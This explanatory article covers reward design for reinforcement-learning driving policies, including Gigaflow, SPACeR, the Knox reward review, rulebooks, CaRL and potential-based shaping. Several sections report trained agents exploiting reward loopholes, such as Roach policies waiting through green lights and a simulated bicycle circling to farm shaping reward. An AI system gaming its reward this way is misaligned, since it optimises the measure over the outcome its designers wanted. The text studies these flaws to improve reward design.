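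The team also added drivers who make mistakes. Up to 5% of the road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments. Gigaflow leaves their experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to deal with their mistakes without learning to make them.

Time pressure comes mostly from the discount factor, which is 0.999 per step. A minute's delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by about 18%, while the explicit time penalty for a minute of driving is only 0.0015. If a red light lasted long enough, running it could therefore be worth the stop-line penalty. To prevent this, the team limited red lights in the simulator to 10 seconds. A wait that short reduces the goal's value by only about 3%, so drivers with a substantial stop-line weight had nothing to gain by running the light. The trained policy still waited at longer red lights in later tests.

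The reward used by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues contains a good deal of human knowledge about traffic, including which way to face, where to drive in a lane and when to stop, although they describe it as minimalistic and stress that they used no human driving data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cite the reward's nine individually tuned terms as an example of the laborious reward design they want to avoid.

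### What the benchmarks measured

The team tested one trained policy in three simulators without further training. The table shows the policy's results beside those of the best rival system in the team's own comparison.

| Test | Best rival | Gigaflow | How other vehicles behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 | Follow programmed rules, with staged hazards |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenarios | 92.2 | 93.8 | Follow lane centres by rule |
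| Waymax | At most 94.3 | 99.2 | Follow recorded paths, with speed set by rule |

The three tests define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score excludes red-light violations and strongly rewards progress. It is impressive that one policy did well on all three. The Waymax comparison is less rigorous because the team devised the combined score itself and had to assume perfect progress for the competing methods.

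The scenarios in both nuPlan and Waymax were recorded from real traffic, but a simple program controlled the speed of the other vehicles, so no person was reacting to the policy. The paper's abstract still describes these scenarios as tests among human drivers.

The Gigaflow car was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Its developers reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed most of the others to program-controlled cars swerving into the policy's car, or to scenarios that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping. They reached a similar conclusion about all 15 collisions in nuPlan. These are the developers' own judgements, although they published videos of every case.

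In a separate robustness test, copies of the policy drove among one another with the cautious settings. They averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between collisions or departures from the road. This is more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, but the two figures are hardly comparable. Every simulated driver was a cautious copy of the same policy, so the result shows that the policy drives extremely well among copies of itself. The team had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and made decisions more frequent. The policy also received the exact positions of nearby vehicles and treated them as slightly larger than they were.

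Others have since built on the approach. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained with Gigaflow's ideas for the Estonian city of Tartu did not match Gigaflow's benchmark results, partly because they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticise Gigaflow for using variants of a few synthetic maps and for leaving out construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Their simulator adds these to maps of real streets. They report that a policy trained in it, also without human demonstrations, scores highest on both the nuPlan test and a harder set of unusual situations. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of moving, whereas Gigaflow treats them all as vehicles of different sizes.

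### Driving among people

A driving policy trained among copies of itself may fail among human drivers, even though a chess program trained against itself can usually beat people. Driving also requires coordination, and several conventions may work equally well among copies of one policy. If every car in a simulated city learned to yield to traffic from the left, the city could run smoothly, but the same habit would cause crashes in a city where people yield to traffic from the right. The reward may not reveal the problem, because all the simulated cars reach their destinations without colliding.

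Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Designers can add a penalty for each strange habit they discover, as Gigaflow's designers do for reversing, or use human driving data to discourage strange habits in general.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, take the second approach. Their method, SPACeR, starts with a large model that has learned from recordings to predict what human drivers do. During self-play, each car receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. It can also receive a reward for choosing actions that the human-driving model considers likely. Finally, training penalises the difference between the policy's probabilities and the model's:

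D = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / h(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, h(a) is its probability under the human-driving model, and the sum covers all possible actions. This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the model predicts that a person at a narrow gap would wait 80% of the time and go 20% of the time. A policy that goes 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.15, while one that goes 30% of the time has a divergence of 0.03. The penalty strongly discourages the first policy and hardly affects the second. A policy can still depart from human habits where the gain in task reward outweighs the penalty.

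Chang and colleagues measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings by speed, distance to other road users and position on the road. SPACeR raised the score from 0.710 for ordinary self-play to 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about a tenth as fast. The gain was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, from 0.648 to 0.729. Most of the improvement came from the divergence penalty. Without it, rewarding likely actions made the policy less varied and did little for realism. With the policy tied to human driving, the team could remove the reward for reaching a goal, which improved realism further.

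A high realism score doesn't necessarily mean good driving. In one recording, a driver turned into a car park. SPACeR's car drove straight on without leaving the road, and it scored lower on the benchmark for not making the same turn.

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first trained a small imitation policy on recordings of human driving, then trained a new policy through self-play with a penalty for diverging from the imitation policy. They swapped the two sets of probabilities in the divergence formula, so the penalty grows sharply when the new policy almost rules out something people often do. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of simulated driving.

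They then placed the policy in 10,000 recorded scenarios that it had not trained on. It controlled one car, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Human data used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
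| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car also left the road about twice as often, so the share of completely successful trips hardly changed. The benefit was clearer in the severity of the crashes. With human data, the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

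Tying the policy to human data also stopped it from rushing. Cars trained by pure self-play finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for those tied to human data. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the rushing to discounting. The same effect was useful in the robot arms but is less desirable in traffic.

These figures don't show how much human data would improve Gigaflow, because the comparison policy had none of Gigaflow's rewards for comfort or lane position. The test also can't show how well the car would negotiate with real people, because the recorded drivers can't react to it by braking when it pushes in or speeding up to close a gap. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and report that the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 most difficult scenarios.

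### Fine-tuning a policy that copies people

Many driving models rely much more heavily on human data. They first learn by imitation, and reinforcement learning then refines them. Waymo researchers combined the two methods in 2022 to make an imitation policy more reliable in difficult scenarios. By 2026 there were dozens of variants, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys.

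Imitation learning usually scores a planned path by its distance from the one a person took. Two paths can be equally close to the human one even though one is smooth and the other involves needless hard braking, whereas a reward can penalize the braking and score the smooth path higher.

Many of the newer systems use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which was first developed for language models. The policy proposes several trajectories for the same scene, and a program scores each one. A trajectory's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Training then uses these advantages much as PPO does, but compares each trajectory with the others in its group instead of with a value network's estimate.

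Suppose a delivery van blocks part of the lane, and the policy proposes four trajectories in response. In this made-up example, a trajectory that hits something or leaves the road scores 0. Any other scores the average of its progress and comfort, each rated from 0 to 1.

| Trajectory | Collision or off road? | Progress | Comfort | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes smoothly | No | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +1.23 |
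| Waits behind the van | No | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.31 |
| Swerves past at the last moment | No | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clips the van | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.54 |

The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.32. Training makes the smooth pass much more likely and waiting slightly more likely. It makes clipping the van less likely and has no direct effect on the probability of the swerve.

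If the designers instead give progress a weight of 70% and comfort 30%, the smooth pass still comes first with 0.86, but the swerve now scores 0.70 and waiting 0.44. The average is still 0.5, so training encourages the swerve and discourages waiting. Yang and colleagues note that developers usually tune such weights by hand, and that researchers have rarely studied how best to combine the parts of the reward.

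The method also depends on the policy proposing trajectories that earn different scores. If all four had waited behind the van, their scores would have been identical and the policy would have learned nothing. Identical scores are common on quiet roads, where every proposal scores well. A policy also can't be rewarded for the smooth pass if it never proposes it, and policies trained by imitation tend to propose slight variations on what people did. Some systems therefore sample different manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and staying put. Others add examples of risky situations and recoveries, or of moments when a human driver had to take over. These takeovers are used to identify situations worth practising, rather than to end the reward as in Wayve's experiment.

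Fine-tuned policies score well on standard tests. Most of those in the survey score around 90 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark based on recorded scenes. The survey's tables list each system's final score but not its score before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. Some developers also use the NAVSIM score as the training reward. In that case, a high score shows that training raised the reward, but it is not an independent check on the driving.

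NAVSIM is also an undemanding test. The policy plans once, and the simulator follows the plan for a few seconds while other vehicles do not react. Bench2Drive is harder because the policy drives continuously among vehicles that respond to it. The survey gives results on both tests for three systems.

| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 31% |
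| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 58% |

EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score of any system in the survey but completed fewer than half of the Bench2Drive tests. AutoVLA has the lowest NAVSIM score of the three and the highest success rate. The systems differ in many ways besides their rewards, and DriveDPO learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories instead of numerical scores. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a high NAVSIM score as evidence that a car can drive.

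Tests on real vehicles are less common. Yang and colleagues list several systems tested on real cars, but the vehicles, sensors, routes and measures differ too much for a fair comparison.

### From research to cars on sale

Several companies have published research on these methods, but the policies they publish may differ from the ones in their cars. Wayve's statements from 2018 and 2019 describe early experiments and give little information about its current product. Apple's Gigaflow team worked entirely in simulation and warns that others would have to transfer the policy to real vehicles before making claims about its performance on the road. Applied Intuition presents its SPACeR and TerraZero as tools for testing and training driving software.

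NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is closer to use in a car. The model explains its decisions in words, and Yang and colleagues report that its reward includes a penalty for explanations that don't match what the car does. They also cite a response time of 99 milliseconds, which is important because a policy that drives well but reacts slowly is of little use on the road. However, that penalty is only one part of the reward, and it doesn't show how the model weighs a collision against a delay.

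None of this work identifies the full training reward behind a driving system released by Waymo, Tesla, Wayve, NVIDIA or a Chinese supplier. Knowing that a company uses reinforcement learning would reveal little about how its cars behave. For example, Gigaflow's drivers all learned from the same nine reward terms, yet some stopped at red lights while others drove through.

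## Weighing safety against progress in one number

A self-driving car should give passengers a quick, smooth ride, avoid collisions, obey traffic law, save fuel and account for its effect on cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers. A reward has to combine these aims into one number, usually by scoring each aim, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results.

Every set of weights fixes an exchange rate between the aims, whether or not the designers thought of it that way. If the reward function gives 10 points for a kilometre of progress and deducts 5 for running a red light, then running the light is penalised as much as losing half a kilometre of progress.

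### Missing aims and aims counted twice

An aim that the designers leave out of the reward has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for progress that ignores the passengers' experience, so a car trained on it can accelerate and brake violently without penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine publications whose rewards leave out comfort, and finds that researchers consistently overlook fuel and other running costs.

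A reward can also count the same aim twice. Suppose it includes one penalty for collisions and another for repairs to the car, and both cover damage to the car. If that damage is worth 3 points in each penalty, avoiding it saves 6 points, so the reward favors causing up to 6 points of harm to someone else's property instead. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repair costs, and counting the repair costs only once.

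Even a single aim, such as progress, can be hard to score. An obvious measure, the share of the route covered, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much rather have the second.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every aim in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, preventing a death would be worth 11.6 million km. People may dispute either price, but both are explicit. Some harms are harder to convert to money, such as the time a driver loses in court or the fear a passenger feels when the car brakes late.

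### What the review of driving rewards found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined 10 of them closely, asked the researchers for details missing from the papers, and then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

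| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring the outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preferences | Does a drive that people consider clearly worse earn a higher return? | Yes for 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Does driving still beat parking at a crash rate people would reject? | Yes for all 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Has a policy learned bad behaviour that the reward encourages? | No disastrous cases, but one racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
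| Missing aims | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | Illustrated, not counted |
| Redundant aims | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Illustrated, not counted |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the policy behaved well? | Yes for all 8 papers whose designers described the process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the reward, the discount, the step length or the conditions that end an attempt? | Yes for 9 of 10 papers |

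The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for only nine of the ten rewards, because collisions appeared impossible in the tenth paper's simulated task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

One of the seven came from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), who trained a simulated car to drive through a roundabout. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, the crash earned 601.5 points, staying parked earned −50 and completing the route earned 1,225. The collision penalty was 10 points, which a car travelling at 5 metres a second earned back in 0.2 seconds.

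A completed trip still scored about twice as much as a crash, so this reward encourages the car to arrive safely if it can. But if a stationary obstacle blocks the lane, the reward subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so waiting for 10 seconds is penalized as much as a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car in this position may score higher by driving into the obstacle, whereas a person would wait.

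Another of the seven rewards was for a racing video game and had no collision penalty. Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the safety standards of real roads.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A simple example shows why the penalties are far too small. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 10 points if it crashes. Crashing halfway scores 50 − 10 = 40 points, well above the 0 points for staying parked.

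Suppose the designers want parking to be the better choice for any car that crashes more than once per million kilometres. At exactly that rate, a car earns an average of 10 million points between crashes. The penalty must cancel those points, so it has to be 10 million points, a million times larger than before.

In general, a car that earns c points per kilometre and drives D kilometres per crash collects cD − P points for each crash, where P is the penalty. This equals the zero points for parking when

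P = c × D

The penalty must therefore equal the points per kilometre multiplied by the acceptable number of kilometres per crash. The crash rate at which driving and parking have equal returns is the reward's *indifference point*. With a penalty of 10, it is one crash per kilometre. A car that crashed halfway through every trip would average 5 km per crash, so driving it would have a higher return than parking it.

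The two rewards that passed the preference check have indifference points that Knox and colleagues could calculate. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to cross intersections with a reward of 1 for success, a penalty of 10 for a collision and a small penalty at each step. Estimated returns were 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for not moving. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and waiting are equal when

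0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is one crash per 0.11 km. For the second reward, which Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019) used to train a policy to drive through crowds, the indifference point is one crash per 1.02 km.

To roughly estimate how often a drunk teenager crashes, Knox and colleagues multiplied the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, from Cai and colleagues, would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as this estimate.

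The comparison is imperfect because crashes per kilometre should be higher in a crowd or at an intersection than on an average journey, and the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. But these problems are unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

An indifference point describes what a reward favours when safety and progress conflict, but a trained car may crash far less often than this suggests. For Gigaflow's most cautious drivers, the reward for reaching four waypoints could offset the penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres a second. Yet they very rarely crashed in simulation, because they could usually reach their goals without hitting anything. A lenient penalty does the most harm where the safe option means giving up a lot of progress, as in heavy fog or at a blocked junction.

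Discounting weakens the penalty further. Knox and colleagues left it out of their calculations, although nearly all the papers used it in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a penalty 30 seconds away is weighted by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The penalty of 10 million points would count as about 490,000, while rewards for progress in the next few seconds would lose much less of their value.

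Discounting has little effect on emergency braking, because a crash two seconds away keeps 82% of its weight. It has a much larger effect on decisions made well in advance, such as whether to join a fast road in poor visibility. Some designers discount more heavily. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) used a discount factor of 0.9, and if their steps also lasted 0.1 seconds, a crash three seconds away kept 4% of its weight.

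### Would the car refuse to move?

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if it crashes once per kilometre and loses 10 million points each time, almost any movement scores worse than staying still. The policy may therefore learn not to drive, which is the better choice at its current skill level, and then it never gets the practice that would make driving score higher.

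Knox and colleagues offer two replies. The first is to start with a policy that already drives competently, such as one trained to copy human drivers. Because this policy crashes less from the start, it is less likely to learn to stop moving.

The other is to raise the crash penalty during training. If driving earns 10 points per kilometre, a policy that crashes once per kilometre still gains points by driving when the penalty is just under 10. Once the policy can drive 1,000 km between crashes, the designers can raise the penalty to nearly 10,000, and they can keep raising it as the policy improves until it reaches its intended value. The low penalties are used only early in training to help the policy learn, so the final reward still reflects how much risk people would accept.

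These replies show that a reward can be lenient for a beginner without staying lenient, but not that either method works at the necessary scale. Knox and colleagues list a practical demonstration as future work. If a policy crashed once per million kilometres, the learner would also have very few crashes from which to estimate the effect of the final penalty.

### Ranking the aims

Designers can rank the aims instead of choosing an exchange rate between them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A *rulebook* is a set of rules, some ranked above others. Every possible outcome gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for full compliance.

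One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule it breaks less badly. When all the rules are in a single order, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The highest-ranked rule determines which outcome is better, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie.

Suppose a car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle, but can avoid it by crossing a double line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. This decision requires no weights, and increasing the penalty for crossing lines could not change it, however large the increase.

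The scores still matter when a car has to break a rule. If a speeding rule scores 1 for any speed over the limit, a car already over the limit has no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues instead measure how long the car spends above the limit, and can multiply that time by how far over the limit it is. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the human body, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still brake.

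Designers can also leave some rules unranked. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle either by staying in its lane with little clearance or by crossing the lane boundary to leave more room. If neither the lane rule nor the clearance rule ranks above the other, the rulebook allows both manoeuvres. A country or company can later choose between them by adding a ranking, without changing the earlier ones.

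Designers who rank rules have to make some uncomfortable choices explicitly. In another example, a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the next one. Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those that someone else causes, so the car hits the obstacle. But a car that followed this ranking strictly would also accept a severe crash that wasn't its fault to avoid a light scrape that was. Designers could prevent this by placing a rule about injuries higher in the order, but they would have to think of adding it.

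Censi and colleagues write that nuTonomy's cars planned their routes through traffic in this way, although they add that this doesn't necessarily represent the company's products. Their rulebook compares the outcomes of particular paths, but a reinforcement learner has to compare risks, which is harder. Every drive carries some chance of a collision, so if any reduction in collision risk outranks any amount of progress, the best policy is to stay parked.

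Li and Czarnecki (2019) trained a driving policy with ranked aims, each with a threshold that the designers had to tune by hand, according to Abouelazm and colleagues. A threshold can keep the car moving, but choosing it means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is the judgement that ranking was supposed to avoid. If designers want a limit to hold regardless of the reward, they can instead enforce it with a separate safety layer.

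### Making route completion the main reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, keep a numerical reward but remove most of the separate terms. At each step, the car receives

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed during that step. Each p is 1 if the car follows a given rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it breaks it. A factor of 0.5 for speeding, for instance, would halve the reward for any step in which the car speeds. A serious infraction ends the attempt, so the car can't earn any reward for the rest of the route. T is an additional penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and is 0 otherwise.

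In CaRL, the total reward for progress can never exceed 100 and a stationary car earns nothing. This prevents a loophole that the team found in Roach, an earlier system with a more complicated reward. Roach's reward adds terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car receives the full speed reward at every step. Because red lights in the simulator last much longer than green ones, some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

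The team trained policies on both rewards with PPO and varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps used for each network update. They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction.

| Reward | Score with 256 steps | Score with 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 | 2 |
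| CaRL's route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck and didn't drive on many routes, because a stationary car already scored well on position and direction. CaRL's policy improved. Larger mini-batches also let the team spread the work over many simulators at once, and CaRL's policy reached a score of 64 after 300 million steps of experience.

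Roach scored 42 points less than this final version, but it had trained on about a thirtieth as much data. The fairer comparison is between each reward's best result in the table, 38 against 34, and scores varied by several points between training runs. The simpler reward therefore helped mainly by allowing training to be scaled up. Gigaflow shows that a sum of many terms can also work at a very large scale, so the problem may lie in particular terms, such as Roach's reward for matching a desired speed.

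CaRL's reward would still fail Knox and colleagues' preference check. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and one that never starts earns 0. But waiting loses no points, so the reward gives a car stuck behind an obstacle no incentive to ram it.

The car does have an incentive to take risks. Suppose it is stuck halfway, and a risky overtaking manoeuvre would let it finish the route and earn the remaining 50 points. Ignoring discounting, the attempt is worth making even if it ends in a crash 97% of the time, because 0.03 × 50 − 0.97 × 1 is positive. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that, early in training, the car would not be penalised for starting to drive, which is the reason Knox and colleagues anticipated. They do not describe raising T later.

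### Penalising danger before a crash

A collision penalty gives a near miss the same score as a comfortable gap. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, add a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to something. For a car following another, the safe gap is the distance needed to avoid a collision if the car in front braked hard while the one behind accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently. With their settings, two cars travelling at 5 metres a second need a gap of about 6 metres. The penalty is highest when the cars are about to touch and falls almost to zero beyond the safe gap.

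They based the structure of their reward on rulebooks but still used a weighted sum. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. The team did not give progress the lowest priority, as some rulebooks do, because the car might then learn to stay still. They also left out a penalty for running out of time, since a car sometimes has to wait at a junction.

The team tested the policies at simulated intersections without traffic lights. The table compares the reward with and without the risk term.

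| Traffic | Risk term | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| Light | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Heavy | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Heavy | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell sharply, but the car left the road much more often. In heavy traffic, the increase in road departures was about half as large as the reduction in collisions. The team describes this as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The increase may also reflect the reward, since the new penalty applies when the car gets close to vehicles and obstacles but not when it approaches the edge of the road. Even the better policy collided in more than a third of its attempts in heavy traffic.

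### Testing the terms separately

Designers can learn what each part of a reward contributes by removing it and training again. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PerlAD* for a policy that drives from camera images. The policy learns to choose its path mostly by imitation, and to control its speed by reinforcement learning in two-second simulations.

The reward's trade-offs are easy to see in its penalties. At each simulated step, the policy loses 50 points for overlapping a pedestrian, 30 for a vehicle and 10 for a traffic cone. It also loses 30 for crossing a double line, the same penalty as for hitting a vehicle for the same length of time. Under a rulebook that ranked collisions above lane markings, the two would never be equal. The policy also loses points for straying from the recorded human-like trajectory, and at the end it receives up to 1 point for progress.

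Gao and colleagues trained a policy on each of five combinations and tested the policies on ten difficult simulated routes. The recorded trajectory came from an expert driving program.

| Terms in the reward | Driving score | Routes completed perfectly | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from recording | 53.6 | 20% | 0.83 |
| Distance, collisions | 63.5 | 20% | 0.41 |
| Distance, collisions, lanes | 67.3 | 40% | 0.21 |
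| Collisions, lanes, progress | 65.7 | 30% | 0.31 |
| All four | 74.0 | 40% | 0.09 |

Adding the collision penalty halved the collision rate, as expected. Adding the reward for progress reduced it again, from 0.21 to 0.09 collisions per 100 metres, which is more surprising because progress and safety are supposed to compete. The measure itself may explain part of this drop, since a car that drives further with the same number of collisions has a lower rate per metre.

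The progress term is also tiny, worth at most 0.14 points after discounting at 0.9 per step, compared with 30 for overlapping a vehicle on the first step. It could still influence training, because the policy learns by comparing the results of 32 choices for the same scene, each drawn from 13 possible speeds. When none of the choices leads to a collision or a crossed line, a small difference in progress can affect which speeds the training encourages. Judging a term's influence therefore requires knowing how often the larger terms apply, as well as the term's weight.

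With only ten routes, a difference of 10 percentage points in perfect completions is one route. The collision rates are more informative, but they come from routes chosen to be difficult. The policy's best rate was about one collision per 1.1 km, close to the indifference point of the strictest reward in Knox and colleagues' review.

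## Reward shaping and how hints can change the goal

Some terms in a reward measure things people want for their own sake. Saving fuel is one, because a trip that uses less fuel is better if nothing else changes. Staying near the centre of the lane is usually only a means to safe driving, and a good driver moves over to give a cyclist more room. A reward for keeping to the centre is therefore reward shaping, a hint about how to drive.

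Knox and colleagues treat a learner's reward as the sum of a true reward and a shaping reward, or hint. Training that raises one part of the true reward while lowering another can still improve a car's trip overall. For example, a car with a penalty for fuel costs may accelerate less, but if the designers have weighted fuel correctly, it will still accelerate to avoid a collision. If the car gives up safety to collect more of the hint, the trip only gets worse.

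Knox and colleagues sum up the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Designers often ignore it because a reward for outcomes alone can be too rare to learn from. In *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm rewarded only for success still could not open a hinged box after an hour of training. In driving, much of the useful feedback comes at the end of a trip that may last minutes or hours.

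### A loop worth more than the task

Suppose an arm earns 1 point for every centimetre it moves a peg towards a socket and loses nothing for moving away. Inserting the peg earns 100 points and ends the attempt. An arm that starts 20 cm away and inserts the peg directly earns 20 + 100 = 120 points.

The arm could instead move 5 cm towards the socket and 5 cm back every 2 seconds. Each round trip earns 5 points, so a minute of this earns 150. If nothing else ends the attempt, the arm earns more by never inserting the peg. Even if the reward for insertion were raised to 1,000 points, the arm could earn more by moving back and forth for about seven minutes.

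A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. In a one-minute attempt, the arm can move back and forth for 56 seconds, insert the peg in the last 4, and score 260 points.

Discounting can hide the fault. At ten steps a second and with a discount factor γ of 0.99, moving back and forth forever has a return of about 26, while an insertion one second away has a return of more than 90. With γ at 0.999, the loop's return is about 250 and the insertion's is about 104. An engineer who raised γ to help the arm learn a longer task might find that the arm stopped inserting pegs.

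Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into such a loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius takes the bicycle about 40 metres towards the goal and 40 metres back, and only the movement towards the goal affects the reward.

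Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a soccer robot. The robot should score goals, but its designers also reward it for getting the ball, and the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. If a touch earned 1 point and a goal 100, a robot that tapped the ball twice a second would earn 120 points in a minute, more than it would for a goal. The slides use this as a teaching example, so the bicycle case is stronger evidence.

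### Hints that cancel out

The arm can exploit its reward because it earns points for moving towards the socket but loses none for moving away. If it lost 1 point for each centimetre it moved away, a round trip would earn nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general rule for this kind of fix in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

The designers give every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which usually estimates how promising the state is. When the machine moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

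F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designers choose. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible return. The reason is easiest to see by adding up the extra rewards over three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and only the first and last potentials remain, however long the attempt. If the last one is zero, the hints add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt started. The returns of all policies from that starting point shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal too.

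If the arm's potential is minus its distance to the socket in centimetres, and there is no discounting, moving from 20 cm to 15 cm earns −15 − (−20) = 5 points, and moving back earns −5. Thirty round trips now earn nothing, while direct insertion still earns 120 points. A simple test from Brown University for any set of hints without discounting is that they must add up to zero around every loop that returns to the same state.

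Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

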